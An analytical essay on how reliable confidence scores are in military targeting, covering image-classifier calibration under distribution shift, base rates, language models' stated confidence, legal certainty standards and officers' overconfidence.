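*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how this shift affects confidence scores on satellite and aerial images. The researchers attached the same simple classifier to each of 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Eight encoders had been trained on satellite or aerial imagery, and most of the others on ordinary photographs. The researchers tested them on clean images and then on the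 same images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and the ECE was typically under 0.04 without any correction. Accuracy fell to 34% at the third level of cloud and to 15% at the fifth, where cloud covered the whole image. Confidence fell much less. At the fifth level, the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the encoder, and nearly all of that error was overconfidence. Someone later in the process who received only the label and the score would miss the cloud that an analyst looking at the image would notice.

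Temperature scaling made no useful difference. For the encoders trained on satellite imagery, the expected calibration error at the third level of cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. The researchers had chosen the temperature using clean images, as a developer would have to, since images from a future war aren't available. A different kind of classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

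A common safeguard is to let the software handle the cases it scores highly and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Lehmann and colleagues tested a version of this by discarding the least confident tenth of the outputs. On clean images, this raised the accuracy of the rest. As the images got worse, which is when an army would most need the safeguard, the gain shrank towards zero because many of the wrong answers now had high scores and were not discarded.

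These defects were simulated, and the researchers didn't retrain the encoders, which might have helped. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models and tested them on real shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in a new place. Their results are more encouraging. Large pre-trained networks given further training for the task were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Averaging several models also helped. For a single model, the most effective step was to include a few unrelated images when correcting the scores, so that the correction took some account of unfamiliar input.

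But improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar images. A developer who makes a detector cautious enough for an unfamiliar front may make its scores too low on the training range, where the buyer is likely to test it. Buyers may not get the information they need to judge this. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers presenting models for satellite and similar imagery and found that none reported a measure of calibration.

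A well-known military example is a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described in December 2021, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program had worked well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson estimated that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data, but its own confidence was 90%.

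In Simpson's account, the 90% was the program's confidence, though people sometimes retell it as the program's accuracy in an earlier test. He gave no figure for its accuracy in the original conditions. If the 90% confidence and the 25% accuracy are averages over the same images, the ECE was at least 0.65, well within the range that Lehmann and colleagues found under full cloud. The case is weak evidence for anything more precise, because Simpson didn't name the program or say how many images it processed. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also all changed at once, so the account doesn't show which change caused the poor performance.

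Simpson blamed the training data. More data would probably help, but the right kind is scarce. A carmaker can photograph pedestrians from every angle, but few people can photograph Russian or Chinese missile launchers that way. MSTAR, a radar image set for target recognition, contains 3,671 images, according to *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). ImageNet, the standard set of ordinary photographs that Guo and colleagues used, has 1.3 million for training alone. Developers can add artificial images, but these help only to the extent that they resemble what the sensor will record in use.

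### When the target is rare

A score can also mislead when the thing sought is rarer in the field than it was in the test, even if every picture looks like the test pictures. The *base rate* is how common that thing is among everything the system examines.

A hypothetical detector flags 90% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. Developers often test on sets with many launchers, because a handful would be too few to give a good estimate of the share the detector misses. The table compares the detector's results on a test set that is half launchers with its results in two regions of 10,000 vehicles each.

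| | Test set | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Other vehicles | 100 | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| Launchers flagged | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 2 | 198 | about 200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98% | 31% | 4% |

The detector still finds the same share of launchers and wrongly flags the same share of other vehicles. But Region A has 99 other vehicles for each launcher, so even a 2% error rate produces more false flags than true ones.

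Other measures make its performance sound much better. In Region A it classifies 97.9% of all vehicles correctly, so it could be advertised as "98% accurate", but software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate there.

The arithmetic is easier with odds. The detector is 45 times as likely to flag a launcher as another vehicle (90% divided by 2%), so a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 45. In the test set, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 45 to 1, or 98%. In Region A, they rise from 1 to 99 to 45 to 99, or 31%. The same method can adjust an individual score for Region A. If a detector's scores are well calibrated on a half-and-half test set, a vehicle that scores 98% has only a 33% chance of being a launcher in Region A. To have a 90% chance there, it would need a score of about 99.9%.

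Staff could make this correction by hand if they knew the base rate, but they usually don't, because the number of launchers in the region is part of what they are trying to find out. They can at least use a range. If between 10 and 100 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, between 4% and 31% of flags will be right, and either figure is a good reason to look again before firing.

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms if it is independent of the first. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates, using a different kind of sensor, checks the 288 flagged vehicles in Region A. It flags 81 of the 90 launchers and only about 4 of the 198 other vehicles, so 95% of the vehicles flagged by both detectors are launchers. However, requiring both detectors to agree means missing 19 launchers out of 100, compared with 10 for the first detector alone. Raising the threshold on a single detector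 involves a similar trade-off, and the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would cause.

### Confidence that a language model states

Language models produce another kind of score. Probasco and colleagues describe how developers now offer these models to armed forces for tasks such as evaluating intelligence and drafting courses of action. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, using softmax to give each possible next piece a probability. If it answers a multiple-choice question with "B", a developer with the right access can look up the probability it gave to "B". Most users can't, so they ask the model how sure it is. If it replies "90%", it has generated that figure as text, in the same way as it generated the answer.

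*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it examined contain a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. The researchers substantially reduced the calibration error by adjusting the models' internal activity so that stated confidence followed the signal. This suggests that part of the problem is how models report confidence, and that developers can fix that part.

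*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard–easy effect*. In one task the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and stated how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task got easier, but by much less than it should have. If this holds for military questions,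 stated confidence will be most inflated on the hard ones, where staff most want help.

In this task, the stated confidence of models that reason at length before answering had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, against 0.48 for the others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between models. It tested 15 models and one human volunteer on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The volunteer had internet access and a minute per question. The two best models had Brier scores of 0.103, where lower is better, and the volunteer scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the result of guessing at random among four answers and stating 25% confidence every time. One volunteer is a weak benchmark for people in general, but the spread among the models is wide enough to show that the reliability of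 a stated confidence depends on which model gives it.

Users can't see this spread from the confidence scores alone. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked several newer models to read values off charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues ran a harder test. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained, with an average stated probability of 61.7%. The model solved nine (10.3%), which is a remarkable achievement in mathematics, but its forecasts were very poor.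 Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every problem.

The probabilities were still useful for ranking the problems. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time. The model solved 24% of the 17 problems with a stated probability of 75% or more, and 7% of the rest. These estimates are rough because there were only nine successes, but a mathematician could sensibly have used the probabilities to decide which problems to try first. An intelligence staff could likewise use confidence scores to rank leads without taking the scores at face value. This works only while the ranking is reliable, and it mostly wasn't under the heavy cloud in Lehmann and colleagues' experiment.

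The model probably widened the gap by choosing only problems it rated at 50% or more, because it will have kept many whose chances it had overestimated and dropped others it had underestimated. The same thing happens when a target list includes only the highest-scoring candidates. Unless the scores are well calibrated, those that are too high will be concentrated at the top of the list.

Distribution shift also makes stated confidence less reliable. On multiple-choice questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for the models' internal probabilities. In English the two were about equally well calibrated. Staff who use a model on intercepts in a language with little written material online should not assume that its confidence is as reliable as it is in English.

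An AI's confidence can also be a poor guide to who is right when it disagrees with a person. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems built on somewhat older models. When the players and the AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI player answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ.

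These studies are good evidence that a stated percentage needs testing before anyone relies on it. None of them used military tasks, so they give little indication of how large the error would be in a headquarters.

### What the score leaves out

Even a perfectly calibrated score measures only what its developers built it to measure. For a detector, that is roughly the probability that the object in an image belongs to a certain category. A commander deciding on a strike needs to know several other things.

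A confidence score can mislead when the information behind it is out of date. Suppose a detector correctly gives a 95% chance that an object is a launcher at nine o'clock, and half of all launchers of that type move within an hour. By ten o'clock the chance that a launcher is still there is about 48%, but the record still shows 95%. Old information about buildings can be even more dangerous, because a building's use can change while the building stays in place. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that in 2026 the US military missed a note recording that one of its targets in Iran was a school, and that the newer software relies on ageing target databases. A detector could have correctly identified a building in the image without showing that it was a school.

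Decoys can make a target identification unreliable even when two detectors agree. Suppose 100 decoys replace 100 ordinary vehicles in Region A, and they fool both detectors as often as real launchers trigger them. Both detectors then flag 81 launchers, 81 decoys and about 4 other vehicles. Only 49% of these double flags are correct, compared with 95% without the decoys. A third detector that the decoys also fooled would barely improve on that. A sensor that measures something the decoys lack, such as engine heat, would help more than another camera. Some practitioners already restrict the software's use for this reason. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

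The commander must also decide whether the object is a lawful target, and a higher confidence score does not help with that decision. The crew of a tank identified at 97% may be surrendering, and a truck identified with the same confidence may be carrying ammunition or refugees. These facts are often invisible in the image, and a category such as "tank" does not include them.

Finally, a score usually covers only one step in a chain. The four steps might be labelling an object, locating it, checking that it is still there and matching it to the right database entry. If each step is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all four are right 66% of the time, compared with 73% for the three steps in the earlier example. Errors in a real chain are seldom independent, so the actual figure can be higher or lower. It can reach 90% if the same bad image causes all the errors, because they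 then fall on the same targets, and it drops to 60% if each step goes wrong on different targets.

In a rough parallel, Sánchez gave six models a folder of invented financial documents and asked questions that each required two to five linked look-ups. When the folder held only relevant documents, all six models answered every two-step question correctly, but their accuracy on five-step questions ranged from 55% to 86%. With irrelevant documents added, five-step accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%. Each model attempted only seven five-step questions, three times each, and those questions may have been harder in other ways too. Sánchez also works for a company in this business, and some of the study's conclusions depend on how the answers were graded. Still, nobody could have predicted the five-step results from the perfect two-step scores. An army that wants a confidence figure for a strike recommendation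 would have to test the whole chain, from sensor to recommendation, on cases with known answers.

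## How certain a commander must be: costs, law and doctrine

Suppose an army had tested the whole chain and could truthfully tell a commander that a proposed strike had a 90% chance of hitting a genuine military target. The commander would still have to decide whether 90% is enough. That depends on what a correct strike would achieve and how much harm a mistaken one would do, neither of which can be determined by testing the software.

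### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that the target is genuine, *B* the benefit of striking a genuine target, and *C* the cost of striking something else. Both are measured against holding fire, so *B* includes whatever harm the target would have done if left alone. A strike gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is above zero only if

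*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published an equivalent rule to help doctors decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

| Cost of a wrong strike | Threshold | Wrong strikes per 100 at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to *B* | 50% | 50 |
| 4 times *B* | 80% | 20 |
| 9 times *B* | 90% | 10 |
| 99 times *B* | 99% | 1 |

At the threshold, gains and losses cancel out. If *C* is nine times *B*, 90 correct strikes gain 90*B* and ten wrong ones lose the same amount.

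Suppose a headquarters lowers its threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 because it is running short of targets. The change lets through another 100 candidates with an average probability of 85%, so 85 are genuine and 15 are not. If the harm from a wrong strike is nine times *B*, the extra strikes produce a net loss of 50*B*. If it is four times *B*, they produce a net gain of 25*B*. The detector is the same in both cases, and the screen shows only a new threshold. Whoever changed the setting has either decided that a mistaken strike matters less than the headquarters used to think, or accepted 15 more of them without considering the question.

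The right threshold also varies from target to target, so a single setting for a whole region will be too strict for some targets and too lax for others. If *C* starts at nine times *B*, but the suspected launcher is about to fire on a city, which triples the benefit of destroying it, the threshold falls to 75%. If the launcher is instead parked beside a clinic and the harm from a mistake is 19 times the original *B*, the threshold rises to 95%.

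### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares striking now with not striking at all, but commanders can often look again. Suppose *C* is nine times *B* and 100 candidates each have a 95% chance of being genuine, which is above the 90% threshold. Striking all of them gains 95*B* and loses 45*B*, a net gain of 50*B*. A second sensor, with errors independent of the first, confirms 90% of the genuine targets and 10% of the others. Striking only the confirmed ones produces a net gain of 81*B*, so waiting for the second sensor is better unless more than 38% of the candidates leave in the meantime. When the probability is above the threshold, striking is therefore better than doing nothing, but it may still be worse than waiting.

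A single *C* also hides large differences between mistakes. If the ten wrong strikes in a hundred all hit inflatable decoys, the army has wasted ten missiles. The harm is far greater if they hit buses, but the 90% figure is the same. The rule also leaves out civilians killed in a strike on a genuine target, unless someone subtracts those deaths from *B*.

Finally, the rule works only if *p* is a real probability, and a badly calibrated score isn't one.

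### Doubt, precautions and the reasonable commander

International humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, doesn't set a percentage for how certain a commander must be. Most states have joined its main treaty on attacks, Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United States has not, though it accepts many of the same rules.

Under Article 50 of the protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52 applies much the same rule to places normally used by civilians, such as houses and schools. States read these rules less strictly than their literal wording, which would require 100% certainty and which no army could fight under. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the duty to protect the commander's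 own troops.

The presumption still differs from the decision rule, under which a valuable enough target justifies acting on weak evidence. If the suspect might be the enemy's commander-in-chief, *B* could equal *C*, and 51% would be enough. The text of Article 50 makes no allowance for the value of the target, although the British declaration makes some by taking the safety of troops into account.

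Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, which is roughly the legal counterpart of the second look. If another sensor pass is practicable, an attacker cannot skip it because the score is 0.95. What counts as feasible depends on the circumstances, including time, but Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that an army cannot rely on time pressure it created itself, for example by choosing software that produces targets faster than its staff can check them. This is a campaigning organisation's reading, not a court's ruling, but without some such limit an army could reduce its duty to verify by working faster. The hard cases will be those in which the launcher really is about to move and the headquarters is also short of analysts because it has taken on too many targets.

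Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, state in words how certain a commander must be. American rules in Iraq required "reasonable certainty", as NATO's targeting doctrine does. In 2013 the Obama administration set a stricter standard for strikes outside war zones, requiring "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. Neither phrase has an official percentage, but the difference between them fits the formula. Away from a battlefield, missing a target usually puts fewer of one's own soldiers at risk, and after a mistaken strike the country where it happened may stop cooperating with the government responsible.

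When an attack goes wrong, lawyers ask whether the decision was reasonable. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the test as what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, judging in good faith on the information known at the time. A reasonable decision can therefore be lawful even if it kills the wrong people, and a good outcome does not excuse a reckless one. When a commander has used a confidence score, part of the question is whether relying on it was reasonable. A commander who knew that the detector had been trained only on desert images would struggle to defend relying on it in a city. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) reports broad agreement that the law allows people to rely on machines for parts of these judgements, within limits. States still disagree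 about the exact terms.

A scene published in 2026 by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, shows how little all this helps a commander in the moment. At 02:47 a partner country's software recommends a target, "Confidence point nine four". The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal officer. The commander asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, improvises a check with the partner's intelligence staff, and authorises the strike. It goes well, but the commander spends six months wondering which standard applied. Nobody has given the commander a threshold, and a score of 0.94 would pass one of 0.90 but fail one of 0.95. It is also unclear whether the 0.94 refers to the target's identity, its location or the whole recommendation.

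### Should the standard be a number?

One officer may take "reasonable certainty" to mean 70% and another 95%, and neither may notice the difference if both use the same phrase. Stating the threshold as a number would expose the difference and leave a record if someone later lowered it. Human Rights Watch fears that protection for civilians will gradually weaken as armies substitute probabilities for legal judgement. That could happen, but the meaning of "reasonable" can also loosen over time, without any record of the change.

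Dorsey argues against using numbers through the example of one that armies already use, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If a strike is expected to kill fewer civilians than this number, it may go ahead without higher approval or further legal steps. The United States and some allies used such values in the campaign against Islamic State, and journalists have reported that Israel used them in Gaza. Dorsey objects that the law requires a commander to weigh expected civilian harm against the advantage of each particular attack, whereas the cut-off replaces this weighing with a comparison to a figure fixed in advance. In Dorsey's view, this reduces people to data points and leaves the officer approving strikes without exercising judgement. Software makes this worse by producing more estimates, faster. An early estimate can also act as an anchor, so that a commander who later receives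 different information adjusts the first figure slightly instead of reconsidering it.

This argument is persuasive against a fixed number of acceptable deaths. Five deaths might be excessive if the target is a lone lookout but not if it is a missile battery about to fire on a town, yet the cut-off is the same for both. The argument is less persuasive against a cut-off for the probability that a target is genuine. Probability is suited to questions of fact, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, rather than judgements about values, such as whether five deaths are excessive. Whether a person is taking part in the fighting falls somewhere in between, because it is a question of law as well as fact. Dorsey also writes that algorithmic data processing leaves no room for uncertainty, which seems wrong for software that attaches a confidence score to its output, even if the score is poor. The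 argument as a whole rests on legal reasoning and reported practice, not on measurements of whether commanders decide worse when they have a cut-off.

A threshold's effect depends largely on how commanders treat the strikes that meet it. A casualty cut-off of zero would protect civilians by sending every strike expected to kill one to a higher headquarters. A cut-off becomes a problem when staff treat any figure below it as approval. Commanders could likewise use a probability threshold as a minimum, rejecting any strike that fails it and only then starting the legal assessment of the rest. This fits the decision rule, which gives a necessary condition for striking, and it preserves the duty to verify. The practice may not survive in a headquarters where each person has about a minute per decision, because people under that pressure have a strong incentive to treat a minimum as permission.

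### Which rules cover decision-support systems

Humanitarian law covers these systems indirectly, because it binds the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever tools they use. Policies written specifically for military AI have more gaps in their coverage.

The best-known policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, according to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A separate software platform such as Maven influences that selection by suggesting targets, but it is not itself a weapon, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive does not cover it. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting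 Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) attributes the wider neglect of such software to an assumption that tools which only assist a human decision are harmless.

This may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requiring yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS favours treating the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring much decision-support software within the rules. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also put the deadline in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

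A revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could loosen the rules as well as extend them. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Vincent (2026) reports in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* that the letter also asked about targeting recommendations from decision-support systems.

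A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's draft left more to the Pentagon. After the strikes on Iran, lawmakers also wanted rules for the software that helped plan them (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). These were committee texts from the summer, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would pass the full Congress.

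The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative that dozens of states have endorsed, applies more broadly, to military AI in general. Though not legally binding, it calls on states to train the people who use or approve such systems, partly to reduce automation bias. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch still listed it among states' commitments in this area, but criticised such documents for their abstract language. NATO's principles and British policy also apply to military AI generally, and The Cove finds their wording similar to the American directive's. NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and Britain for "appropriate human oversight". All three describe what the human should do but don't specify how sure that person should be.

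The main United Nations negotiations leave out decision-support systems. In November 2026 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They put off deciding whether it will be binding because the United States and Russia, among others, opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The mandate covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so it excludes systems that leave the formal decision to a person. Separate informal UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 covered military AI more widely, and Human Rights Watch used them to call for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system. Blanchard and Bruun had set out three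 options a year earlier: add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a new process for it, or give it no special treatment. Unless states widen the November mandate, it makes the first option harder until at least 2028.

### Who sets the threshold, and who answers for it

A developer usually ships detection software with a default threshold. A contractor's engineer may change it during installation, and data staff at a headquarters may change it again. The commander may never learn that the threshold exists. Yet it implies a ratio between *C* and *B*, and governments and senior commanders normally make that sort of judgement when they write rules of engagement. An engineer can tell them how many genuine targets and how many mistakes to expect at 0.80 and at 0.90, but they should choose between the two.

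Even if nobody changes the threshold, its effect can change when the model is updated. If the new model gives 0.92 to images that the old one scored at 0.85, those images now pass a threshold of 0.90. The Cove asks whether an army should repeat its legal review of a decision-support system whenever the supplier retrains or replaces the model. The problem is worse for a commander using a partner country's software, because the partner may control both the model and the threshold, while the commander is still accountable under their own country's law.

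Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I make commanders responsible for preventing and punishing breaches by their subordinates. This doctrine is hard to apply to a mistaken confidence score because software is not a subordinate. An analyst who passes on a target with a plausible score of 0.94 may have breached no rule, even if the target turns out to be a bus. If the commander reasonably relied on the analyst, the commander may be blameless too. The person who chose the score threshold never saw the case. The state may still owe compensation, but no individual has to explain why the bus was treated as a target.

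Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. That would help, but the person named will probably be whoever gave the strike its final approval, who may have had no say over the threshold. It would make sense to also name the person who approved the threshold.

Either kind of accountability depends on records. The Cove proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag for the data's origin, and that the commander acknowledge each one before authorising a strike. A later review would record the model, the score and the checks staff had made. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft would go further by creating a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators could use such records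 to work out how often strikes scored above 0.90 had hit their intended targets, and whether the people who chose that threshold had been told to expect that many mistakes.

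## How well officers and analysts judge uncertainty without machines

Researchers can check a person's stated confidence against outcomes, as they can a detector's score, but they need many judgements. A general who gives a battle a 70% chance of success and then loses may have judged badly or had bad luck. Armies rarely keep records of such forecasts, so the best evidence comes from surveys and from a Canadian intelligence office that wrote its probabilities down.

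### A survey of 1,894 officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) contains the largest public collection of such judgements. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than forty countries took surveys at NATO's defence college and at one military college or school each in Canada, Norway and the United States. Almost three quarters were serving military personnel, and officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to take courses like these. The rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies.

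Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgements across the group. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Of the 6,835 answers they gave with complete certainty (0% or 100%), more than a quarter were wrong. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys online did about as badly. In both groups, statements given an 80% chance were true 55% of the time. In the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events, the figure was 75%, but they could research and revise their answers.

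Friedman scored each person with the Brier score, on which lower is better and answering 50% to everything earns 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more probable were true more often, but overconfidence worsened their scores more than that knowledge improved them. On the statements they rated at 90%, they scored about 0.354, whereas an answer of 57% would have scored about 0.245, slightly better than answering 50%. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

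An error of this size would matter in targeting. Suppose a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, so a commander needs to be at least 90% sure to justify a strike. If only 57% of the strikes made with 90% confidence are correct, then 100 of them include 43 mistakes, and the net harm is 330 times the benefit of one correct strike.

Nobody has shown that officers judge targets this badly, though. The officials answered quickly, without looking anything up, and nothing depended on the result. Friedman presents the answers as a measure of intuition, not of considered professional work. The choice of questions may matter too. If the survey included too many surprising facts, respondents would look more overconfident than they are in daily life. The pattern held for almost any subset of the questions, which is reassuring but doesn't fully answer the objection, because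 subsets drawn from surprising questions would have the same bias.

### A tilt towards "yes"

The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were shown. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were false 43% of the time, while statements they rated 10% likely, which expresses equal confidence, were true 32% of the time.

To test whether this was an accident of wording, Friedman ran an experiment. Half of a group estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100% at most. Across 280 questions of this kind, the sum averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

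Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, and advises analysts to spread their probability over several explanations. In 2002, American analysts asked whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets, and the analysts might have done better to ask what uses the tubes could have. Similarly, an officer who has to decide whether a vehicle is a launcher would do better to ask what else it could be.

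### Two minutes of training

Some officials, chosen at random, first spent an average of two minutes reading a short explanation, with a graph, that earlier participants had been overconfident. The 689 people who read it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not (lower is better). The typical answer was about 73% (or 27%) among those who read it and about 78% (or 22%) among those who did not. This extra caution accounted for 91% of the improvement.

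That is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained group still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. They also took the test straight after the warning, so the result doesn't show whether the effect lasts a week, let alone until a war. A general warning to be less sure only helps people who are already overconfident.

### The Canadian forecasts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined forecasts made from 2005 to 2011 by the 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. The analysts gave most of their forecasts a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10. For example, one forecast put the chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months at 1 out of 10. These numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports. Two outside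 experts later checked what had happened.

Of the 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who knew only the overall rate at which the forecast events occurred and gave it every time. The stated probabilities were off by about 13 percentage points on a typical measure, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. The correction that fitted best turned a forecast of 75% into about 90% and cut the error to under 5 points. But Mandel and Barnes fitted and tested this correction on the same forecasts, and they advise other organisations not to copy it without first studying their own forecasting record.

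Vague forecasts may have made the unit's analysts look more accurate than they were, because an analyst who hedges on the hard questions is scored mostly on the easier ones. About 16% of the unit's forecasts used words like "could" or "might" instead of a number, and about a fifth of the numbered ones were too loosely worded for the experts to judge clearly whether they had come true. But when Mandel and Barnes counted each unnumbered forecast as 50%, the Brier score rose only to 0.097.

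They extended the work in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* to 2,013 forecasts stated in words and converted to numbers. These forecasts were also accurate and underconfident, and the researchers found no evidence that the analysts had simply been predicting easy events.

### Why the two results differ

Knowledge explains part of the difference. The Canadian analysts usually had postgraduate degrees and worked on one region for years, whereas the officials answered questions about the whole world. An article in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, points out that people who are right most of the time have little room to be overconfident. The average confidence of an analyst who is right 94% of the time can exceed their accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 40 points for someone who is right 60% of the time.

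The Canadian analysts also wrote their own forecasts and could choose what to forecast and how to phrase it. A commander often doesn't have that choice, because the enemy's actions determine what the commander has to judge.

A manager had the final say on each Canadian forecast, often after other experts had commented, so the numbers measure an organisation's judgement more than one person's. Mandel and Barnes suspect that having to defend forecasts to sceptical readers made the analysts careful, and support this with their finding that underconfidence was greater on the topics that mattered most to policymakers. The analysts were also more underconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, the reverse of what psychologists usually find.

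Review can't be the whole explanation, because other reviewed intelligence has done worse. Friedman cites a study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in American National Intelligence Estimates, which were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. A study of 99 other American forecasts found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. Research on groups has found that discussion helps when members bring different information, but that like-minded people can talk one another into more extreme views.

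Neither group was getting regular feedback, so it explains less than one might expect. The survey participants told Friedman that the idea of receiving such scores was new to them, and the Canadian analysts had no systematic record of their accuracy when they made their forecasts. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations still don't track the accuracy of their forecasts.

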